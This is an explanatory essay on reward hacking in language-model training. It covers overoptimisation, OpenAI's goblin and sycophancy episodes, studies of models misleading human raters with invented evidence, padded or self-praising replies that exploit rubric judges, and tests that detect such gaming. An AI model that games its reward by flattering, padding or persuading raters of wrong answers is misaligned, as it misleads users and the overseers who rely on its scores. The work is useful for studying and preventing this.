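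Training that maximises score minus effort adds quality until the effort of adding a little more equals the gain in score. Extra quality adds 0.5 per unit to the score and takes *q* per unit in effort, so *q* stops at 0.5. Extra use of the marker also adds 0.5 per unit but takes only 0.1*c* in effort, so *c* stops at 5. The score is then 2.75, of which 2.5 comes from the marker.

Now suppose the marker annoys readers more and more as *c* grows, so that the true value of a reply is *q* − 0.1*c*². The trained policy's replies are then worth 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, which is worse than a reply with no quality and no marker, which would be worth 0.

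The developer can also optimise less. If we multiply the score by a strength *λ* before subtracting the effort, training stops at *q* = 0.5*λ* and *c* = 5*λ*.

| Strength *λ* | Quality *q* | Marker *c* | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.375 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.75 | −2 |

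The style score keeps rising even though the actual quality peaks early and then falls, so a developer who watches only the score can't tell that anything is wrong.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions. The reward model stays fixed and keeps giving higher scores for more of the marker, whereas a real one might penalise a reply with ten metaphors. In the example, quality is also independent of the marker, although a longer reply may have room for a second idea. If readers didn't mind the marker at all, the true value would end at 0.5 and the only harm would be an inflated score.

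The reward model doesn't have to be perfect, either. If the marker's weight were 0.1 instead of 0.5, *c* would stop at 1 and the true value would be 0.4.

### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in real models. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. They optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

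As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same replies. They wrote *d* for its square root. When they simply generated many replies and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score followed the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

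where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The true value in the worked example has the same form, *λ*(0.5 − 2.5*λ*). Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve with log *d* in place of the second *d*.

Gao and colleagues also considered the effect of random errors alone. If a reward model's errors were independent of quality and followed a bell curve, some of the optimisation would be wasted on them, but the gold score would keep rising. The gold score fell, so the errors must have been of some other kind. This fits the difference between raters' occasional slips, which weaken a reward, and their shared biases, which can make it favour worse answers.

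Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. At the pace of D'Alonzo's students, labelling 2,000 comparisons would take more than 460 hours, though a modern starting model may need fewer. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked no better than stopping training early.

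These experiments date from the GPT-3 era and used another model's score as the "true" quality. Later work extends the findings to training methods that skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation in these methods too, again with a model, GPT-4, as the judge of quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality.

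Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much extra data helps. With *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* on the KL divergence, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 would add only about 12% to the gain, even if the developer also let the policy move further. This estimate comes from a formula that closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

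In the theory, labels can be noisy but don't systematically favour anything except quality. Human ratings of tone probably do favour other things, so the theory may overestimate what more ratings would achieve.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest public case of a style reward going wrong. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had instructions to be playful, undercut pretension and avoid self-seriousness. Those aims are close to a non-egoic tone. OpenAI trained this personality with a separate reward.

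After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was alarmed. The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users of the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". By those figures, the average Nerdy reply used "goblin" about 78 times as often as the average reply elsewhere.

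The instructions explained part of this, since a playful writer might well mention goblins. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI compared replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI didn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest that yields this percentage is 21, with creature replies scoring higher in 16. If either kind of reply were equally likely to score higher, the creature replies would do so in at least 16 of 21 datasets by chance about once in 75 tries. The same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely.

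OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without them. Reinforcement learning changes weights that the model uses for all its replies, so a habit learned in one setting can appear in others.

Training data then probably reinforced the habit. Developers often fine-tune a model further on its own replies. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many replies that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and unusually many that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A model trained on such replies mentions goblins more often, and some of its new replies can become training examples in turn.

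OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to instructing the coding tool Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

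OpenAI's account gives no absolute rates, so a 175% rise could mean going from one reply in a million to nearly three, or from one in a hundred to nearly three. It also omits whether the reward came from human ratings, an LLM judge or a rubric, how large the bonus for mentioning creatures was, and whether the replies became more playful in other ways. The case shows that a marker spread, but not whether the intended quality rose with it. OpenAI reports no training run without the reward, so its explanation rests on comparisons and timing. That evidence is consistent, and GPT-5.5 behaves as you would expect if the habit was in its fine-tuning data.

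OpenAI points out that one "little goblin" in an answer can be charming. A rater who scores replies one at a time might be right to reward each reply that uses the phrase. The overuse is visible only when someone reads many replies together, so even careful ratings of individual replies can produce it.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

One reward happened to favor goblins, but many reward models give higher scores to certain other markers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite replies to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement or vagueness. They tried to keep everything else the same. For each feature, they compared the preferences of four open reward models and three LLM judges with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs of replies.

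Overall, the models scored the exaggerated version higher more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where their choices differed from people's on more than half of the pairs. In one example, the jargon version replaces a plain statement that exercise helps maintain blood pressure and body weight with one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". In another, a specific claim about visceral fat, inflammation and diabetes becomes several general ones about health and well-being. Both rewrites could pass for depth, the first because it sounds expert and the second because it seems to cover more.

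The disagreement rate overstates the problem for some features. People chose the flattering reply only about half the time, so their majority votes were probably partly luck, and an unbiased model could disagree with many of them. Comparing how often models and people chose the exaggerated reply is more informative. LLM judges chose flattery about 75–85% of the time, while reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. Reward models favored lists about as much as people did, so their preference for formatting isn't simply a machine error.

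The jargon result suggests how a reward model learns to reward a marker of quality. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two replies used jargon, people had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time. Perhaps people were rewarding the expertise that often came with the jargon. When the researchers added jargon to a reply without adding knowledge, people no longer had a reason to prefer it, but the reward models still scored it higher.

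These experiments tested what models rate highly, not what a policy learns from their ratings. For length, there is also evidence on policies. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier team trained a policy on a reward learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and that the policy wrote longer, lower-quality replies.

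### Essays that fooled the graders

People used surface markers of quality to fool automated graders long before language models were trained with such graders. Around 2000, the Educational Testing Service invited writing experts and others to trick e-rater, its essay-scoring program. They found it easier to get scores that were too high than too low. One of the most successful essays repeated the same few paragraphs 37 times.

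In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and several students built the BABEL generator, a program that took up to three keywords and produced a grammatical but meaningless essay. The essays had long sentences full of rare words, and commercial grading software gave some of them high marks.

The automated graders' scores agreed well with those of human readers on ordinary student essays, because students who write more and know more words usually write better essays. That agreement depended on students trying to write well. Once someone wrote to please the program instead, length and rare words no longer indicated quality. Training a policy against a reward model causes the same change, so the reward model's accuracy on ordinary replies is weak evidence that it will withstand optimisation. With enough scored attempts, a policy can find ways to raise its score without the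 ingenuity or motive that Perelman needed.

### Flattery that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In terms of the worked example, the update increased the weight on the marker.

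The small groups of users who tested the new model before release liked it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations found little wrong, but none of those evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

Those signals were less independent of training than they seemed. The user trials' measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trials partly tested whether the model had become better at earning the kind of approval that training had just rewarded. The testers' unease was separate evidence, and it was justified.

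OpenAI presents this as an early assessment. It hasn't published an experiment that isolates the thumbs reward, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also says that desirable aims such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

Flattery can be hard to spot in the wording, so a developer who penalised phrases such as "What a great question" would miss some of it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a model can validate a user's assumptions without explicitly agreeing, for instance by building an argument that suits the user's beliefs and leaving out the evidence against them.

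### Warmth at the expense of accuracy

In the worked example, the marker makes replies annoying, but training for a particular manner can also change what a model tells people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. According to their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the training data came from 3,667 pairs of messages and replies. The researchers had a language model rewrite each reply with more empathy, inclusive pronouns, informality and validation, while trying to keep the content the same.

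The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions with known answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's summary reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

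As a control, the study also fine-tuned models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning itself wasn't the cause. The warm replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length hardly changed the result. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so standard tests could easily have missed the problem.

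Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language and reluctance to contradict people go together in the human writing that models learn from. That is plausible, but the rewriting may also have softened some corrections, in which case the models would have learned to do the same.

The models learned by imitating examples, so there was no score to game. But the results suggest that a developer who rewards tone can't assume accuracy will stay the same. A reward for non-egoic tone might teach a model to defer to users, and a developer who measured only tone wouldn't notice.

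### Persuading the rater

In the examples so far, the policy exploited a reward model or a user's liking for praise. It might also learn to mislead people who are trying to judge carefully. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect.

The researchers used RLHF to train models on two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged whether the answers and programs were correct. They had the passage and three minutes for each question, or ten minutes for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

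| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the outputs more correct. The trained policies argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with invented or selective evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that raters tended to write. Raters spent about as long on these outputs as on the others, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

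Wen and colleagues present this as a natural consequence of standard practice, but researchers who later examined their code found serious flaws in the setup. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), but during training the policy received only the first 482, so it usually couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When the critics repeated the training, the policy ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

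The critics then corrected one of the three settings by supplying the full passages, switching to a newer model that could read them and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the passages short again for the newer model, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. They found that about 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human ratings.

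The original team replied that cutting off long texts is common in training, and that real raters often don't have time to check a long source either. That is a fair reason to study such conditions, but the paper didn't mention them. Its results are decent evidence that a policy can learn to persuade people when the reward can't reflect whether its claims are correct, but poor evidence that RLHF usually does this or that the effect is usually so large.

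The flawed setup, in which the reward model doesn't see the passage, may be more relevant to depth. A rater who doesn't know the subject is in much the same position and has to judge the argument by how it sounds.

### Likely markers for non-egoic tone and depth

Using the markers below is an easy way for a model to score well on the questions in the two codebooks. The markers are inferences from the cases above, since nobody appears to have published a training run that rewarded either quality as defined here.

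| What the codebook rewards | Likely marker | What the user could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the focus on the user | Never writing "I" | Useful statements such as "I can't see the plant from here" |
| Not defending the speaker | Apologising after every correction | Sound advice, when the correction is wrong |
| Not talking down | Asking questions instead of explaining | Information the user doesn't have |
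| Not claiming special insight | "Perhaps" in every sentence | Any sign of which claims are doubtful |
| A relevant new idea | A striking metaphor, technical terms or an invented detail | An idea that is true and useful |
| Weighing considerations | Two balanced paragraphs and the word "tension" | A way to decide |

According to Lyu and colleagues' principle, habits that models already have should spread first. These are likely to be apologies, hedges and balanced paragraphs rather than unusual behaviors.

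Suppose the owner of the fig gets this reply: "You're right, and I'm sorry. The watering may have been too frequent, though every plant is different. What feels right to you now?" It admits the error and doesn't boast or lecture, so it would probably score 0 on all five tone questions, the same as reply B. But it asks the user to decide what to do, whereas reply B explains it. It would still score 0 if the neighbour were wrong about the overwatering, unless the rater knew enough about figs to notice.

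A model could also learn to overuse questions. In the plain reply about the promotion, "Did anyone tell you what the other candidates had?" gives the user something to find out. If raters reward that question, the model may learn to end every reply with one, and as with the goblins, raters couldn't see the fault by reading a single reply.

A model might raise its depth score by telling the user with the job offer, "You would be selling the very hours that make money worth having." A hurried rater could give this full marks for a new idea because it sounds like an insight. But it would fit almost any job with a long commute, and it doesn't use the £400 or the 40 hours. The reply that worked out £10 an hour gave the user a figure to compare with other uses of her evening.

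## Whether checklists scored by a language model are harder to game

A hurried rater may mistake a polished sentence about the value of time for an insight. A checklist gives the rater something more definite to look for, such as whether the reply used the £400 and the 40 hours to work anything out, which is hard to do with style alone.

The main argument for rubrics is that a developer can see which criteria earned the points and reword a bad one. A trained reward model gives only a number, while a language model scoring with a rubric gives a yes or no for each criterion. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes every reward as a compression of many human aims into a simpler score, in which the traits that are easy to measure tend to survive. A rubric also compresses these aims, but the separate verdicts stay visible until they are combined into a score.

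### Adding up the verdicts

The last step is usually a weighted sum. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w_k*, which is positive for a good quality and negative for a fault. The judge sets *g_k* to 1 if the reply has that quality or fault and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A reply's score is the combined weight of the good qualities it has and the faults it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the items. For example, an invented rubric for depth could be used to score two replies to the user with the job offer. The plain reply, quoted earlier, is "You'd be selling those hours for £10 each. Would you take an evening job at that rate?" The list reply is "This is a trade between money and time. Think about your health, your family and your career, and talk it over with someone you trust."

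| Criterion | Weight | Plain reply | List reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out something new from the user's figures | 3 | Yes | No |
| Presents the choice as money against time | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Names at least two other considerations | 2 | No | Yes |
| Suggests a next step | 2 | No | Yes |
| Gives advice that would fit almost any job offer | −1 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 6/10 = 0.6 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

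The two replies tie even though the judge made no mistakes, because the list reply makes up for the missing calculation with two easier items. A developer who saw this table could raise the weight on the first item, but a training run may use thousands of prompts, each with its own rubric, and nobody reads them all.

### Credit for criteria the reply doesn't meet

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a rubric-based reward can fail. The judge may credit a reply with something it doesn't contain, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

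The team at the data company Scale AI trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they ran training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three larger models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) formed a reference panel. On the untrained model's replies, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both. Weak judges are still a common choice because they are cheap.

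Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If a policy newly earns 20 points and the panel rejects 8 of them, the rate is 40%.

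| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rising rate doesn't prove that the policy got better at exploiting the judge. A judge that scores borderline criteria inconsistently will newly credit a few at every check, and once real improvement slows, those make up a larger share of the new credits. But inconsistency can't explain why the weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. The same thing happened in medical runs with policies two and four times as large.

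Training with the weak judge still helped. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 steps and then slipped to 0.277. That is a loss of about a fifth of the gain, calculated from the paper's scores, though the paper says a quarter. With the strong judge, the score ended at 0.316. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between judges with newer policies and a different reference judge. In medicine, the score from the training judge climbed to 72%, while the score from the reference judge peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell.

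Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. The examples here are invented:

- In 36% of cases the judge accepted part of a compound requirement. A criterion asks for the hourly rate and the cost of the train, and the judge accepts a reply that gives only the rate.
- In 35% the judge treated something implied as if the reply had stated it. A criterion asks the reply to admit that the earlier advice was wrong, and the judge accepts "Water less from now on."
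- In 29% the judge matched too loosely. A criterion asks how the commute would affect childcare, and the judge accepts "Think about your family."

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but both made the different kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that these kinds of error reflect general limits of checking replies against rubrics. That may be right, although one language model described every error and another sorted the descriptions, which could make the proportions look more alike than they are. Developers can prevent many errors of the first kind by putting only one requirement in each criterion.

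All these figures use the panel's verdicts as the standard. When the team compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 on an F1 measure averaged over passes and fails, the strong training judge scored 80, and the weak one scored 75–76. The strong judge therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, and the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the 15–28% of new credits. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between runs could be luck.

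### A warning sign inside the policy

Asking three large models about every criterion at every check takes a lot of computation, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no judge. Even before training, the policy writes much better answers when its prompt includes the rubric. In medicine, the panel scored its answers 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 with it. Successful training should therefore teach the policy to write as if it had the rubric, even when the prompt leaves it out.

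The self-internalization gap measures how far it is from doing so. The policy writes ten answers to a question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compute how probable each token of those answers is for the same policy with and without the rubric, and average the difference in logarithms:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\log P(\text{token} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{token} \mid \text{question and rubric})\right]$$

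If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, Δ is log 0.8, or about −0.22. A Δ of zero would mean the rubric no longer makes a difference.

With the weak judge, Δ stopped rising partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's own score peaked at or near the end, so it could not show when to stop early. The correlation between Δ and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate. Stopping when Δ peaked also brought only a modest benefit. In the medical runs with the weak judge, it lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, while stopping when the weak judge's score peaked lost between 0.45 and 1.81.

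This signal can't detect a bad rubric, because it compares the policy with answers written to satisfy that same rubric. With the strong judge, Δ kept improving until the end of training, but the trained policy's answers had problems that the rubric didn't cover.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues found those problems by asking the three panel models to compare medical responses from the untrained policy and the one trained under the strong judge. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it.

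In the ratings they gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02. The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

These judges worked without the prompt's own rubric, but they still had to rate five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and pay special attention to factual errors. They also had to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. These instructions favour the untrained policy's shorter answers, so the 78.4% partly reflects the wording. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts. Where both methods picked a winner, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained policy in 57% of pairs, compared with 82% in the main test.

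Mahmoud and colleagues propose an explanation based on what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts as presence-based, met when the reply contains something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear style, or absence-based, met when it avoids something such as a false statement. About 1% of the weight fitted neither type.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
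|---|---|---|---|
| All presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Safety disclaimers only | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style only | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| All absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Presence-based criteria added about 13 points to the reward, while the decline on absence-based criteria lowered it by about 0.2. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer can be misleading or bloated, so a policy can gain by adding material. Safety disclaimers improved most, and they are probably the easiest to add.

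The longer answers also contained more false claims, apparently because they made more claims overall. When a policy met more presence-based criteria on a prompt, its answer tended to contain slightly more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of them (−0.01). Mahmoud and colleagues note that these correlations don't prove that the mix of criteria caused the decline.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) challenges their explanation. It repeated the medical experiment with another policy and three training runs. Scores on the type of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while scores on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper mainly blames the weighted sum, because grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met recovered about a third of the loss. It also tested the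 reward by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Both explanations are probably right in part. A checklist can't directly reward a quality that none of its criteria mention, however the verdicts are added up. But listing the crucial point doesn't help much if a policy can make up for missing it, as the list reply did in the job example.

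### Rubrics that models write

Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments used rubrics from RubricHub, a dataset generated by language models. HealthBench's physicians gave absence-based criteria 22.5% of the weight, nearly three times the share in RubricHub, so some of the imbalance may come from who wrote the criteria.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested in *RubricBench* how well generated rubrics can replace human-written ones. They collected 1,147 pairs of replies and favoured difficult cases, such as those where the worse reply was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two people independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the replies, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions. Seven language models then chose the better reply under three conditions.

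| Rubric | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| None | 39–57% |
| Written by the judge itself | 47–60% |
| Written by people | 73–85% |

Models scored 22 to 28 points higher with criteria written by people than with criteria they wrote themselves, and the newest models gained nearly as much as the older ones. Extra computation didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it generated for itself, but reached 75% with two human-written criteria per prompt.

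Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues call the second figure a hallucination rate. That term is too harsh, because a criterion can be sensible even if two annotators didn't think of it. The gap in accuracy is better evidence that the generated rubrics missed important criteria.

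One of their cases is closely related to non-egoic tone. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards a reply that points out the missing rate and asks for it. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards a reply that assumes 3% and penalises one that says the answer can't be known without the rate. A policy trained on rubrics like this could learn to sound certain even when information is missing.

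Criteria written by people didn't make the judges reliable either. In another case, a judge noted that a reply had failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. The benchmark also provides little direct evidence about taste, because the reviewers removed subjective criteria. Zhang and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions may not suit creative writing. For tone, a developer can write one codebook by hand and use it for every message. Depth is harder because the best criteria are specific to the question, like the one about an hourly rate for the job offer, so a person or a model has to write new ones each time.

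### From medicine to tone

The remaining conclusions about tone are again inferred from related cases. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers the closest comparison across subjects. It trained policies in four fields with the usual weighted sum, then had two judges compare each policy with the untrained model without using rubrics. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

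| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The results for writing are encouraging, since tone has more in common with writing than with triage. In writing, naming an item without developing it earned almost nothing, so the policy had less to gain from empty additions. The paper does not settle why writing improved. The science results, however, show that the outcome can depend heavily on the judge. LLM judges also often fail to predict which of two texts people find better written, so near-total agreement between two judges is weak evidence that readers would agree.

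Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about self-centred tone. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they deliberately biased the reward. One judge scored replies against a rubric, and a second added a bonus whenever a reply praised itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus both when following instructions and when answering health questions. Its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 after, whereas training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

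In the instruction-following runs, self-praise took hold after about 480 steps, later than some other habits, such as favoring certain words, which took hold after about 115. Here too, a short trial could miss a judge's bias toward self-praise. Wang and colleagues found that the policy exploited a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good replies, and early in training self-praise appeared more often in poor ones. The policy didn't exploit a bonus for blessings and good wishes within the instruction-following run, but it did on health questions. Real judges may be biased toward self-praise without anyone planting the bias. Mahmoud and colleagues cite an earlier project in which models added long evaluations of their own work that fooled the judge. A rubric meant to improve the content of replies could therefore make their tone more egoic.

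A tone codebook has another weakness, because it applies the same questions to every reply. Yang and colleagues point out that if a policy learns an easy way to satisfy a general criterion such as "well-organized", the trick earns reward on every prompt. When they trained without any fix, replies late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. The equivalent for tone might be one modest sentence at the start of every answer.

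The biggest difference between judging medical answers and judging tone is the kind of criterion needed. All five questions in the codebook for non-egoic tone are about faults, so a rubric made from them would check only that faults are absent. Three possible criteria for the reply about the fig show what could happen.

A reply of "Water less." passes the checklist item "The reply doesn't talk down to the user", and so would an empty reply. In medicine the rubric made answers longer, but a rubric that lists only faults would favour saying as little as possible. If every reply to a message passes, as ordinary replies usually would, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

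**"The reply shows respect for what the user knows"** states the same criterion as something the reply should do, which gives the policy something to aim for. But a reply could now earn the point with "You clearly know your plants, but anyone who had touched the soil would have known to stop," where the compliment meets the criterion but makes the condescension worse.

**"The reply says that the earlier advice was wrong."** The user needs the reply to include this statement, because he has to know which advice to discard. "The watering may have been too frequent" only hints at it. A strict judge would refuse the point, while a lenient one would treat the hint as an admission, which is the second kind of error in Mahmoud and colleagues' list.

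Absence-based criteria thus protect against padding but not against empty replies, and they need a judge that can recognise the fault in any wording. That is hard for a judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which barely agreed with experts about whether a supporter had dismissed someone's feelings. Both questions in the depth codebook are presence-based, so depth is closer to the medical case. The codebook's best-idea rule discourages padding, but a judge that matches loosely could still credit a reply for an idea it only names.

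A developer could add a criterion for usefulness so that the reply "Water less." no longer gets full marks. But if the criteria are combined in a weighted sum, a condescending reply could still score well by being useful. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair defects in a rubric before training begins, but someone still has to decide whether usefulness should ever compensate for condescension.

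## Testing for gaming and changing the reward

A developer can learn a lot about a reward before training a policy on it, because the reward will score any text, including text deliberately made worse. The simplest test is to change one thing in each of several ordinary replies and record how much the score changes. Adding a marker of tone or depth shouldn't raise the score, and removing the substance should lower it.

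### Editing replies before training

Reply B to the fig's owner, which admitted the mistake and explained how to water, could go through these edits:

| Edit | Example | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "That was my mistake" in place of "I was wrong" | Stay about the same |
| Add a modest opening | "I'm only here to learn alongside you." | Stay the same or fall |
| Add condescension | "Yellow leaves confuse most beginners." | Fall |
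| Remove the advice | Delete the sentence about letting the soil dry out | Fall |

The paraphrase is a control, since it shows how much the score varies when nothing important has changed. The codebook for non-egoic tone would fail the last test, because it measures only faults in tone.

The edits mentioned earlier from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* were part of a test of this kind, on an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. The full results for the weighted sum also include a control:

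| Edit | Change in reward (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | +1.1 |
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

A paraphrase moved the reward by about a point, so the changes from adding an unnecessary test and removing the key advice are too small to mean much. Both edits made the answer worse, so the reward should have dropped clearly. If the effects add up, replacing an answer's key advice with a medical term would raise its reward by about six points.

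Adding correct material that no criterion required raised the reward even more, by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. After training, the medical policy wrote answers four times as long as before, which a developer could have predicted from the edits alone.

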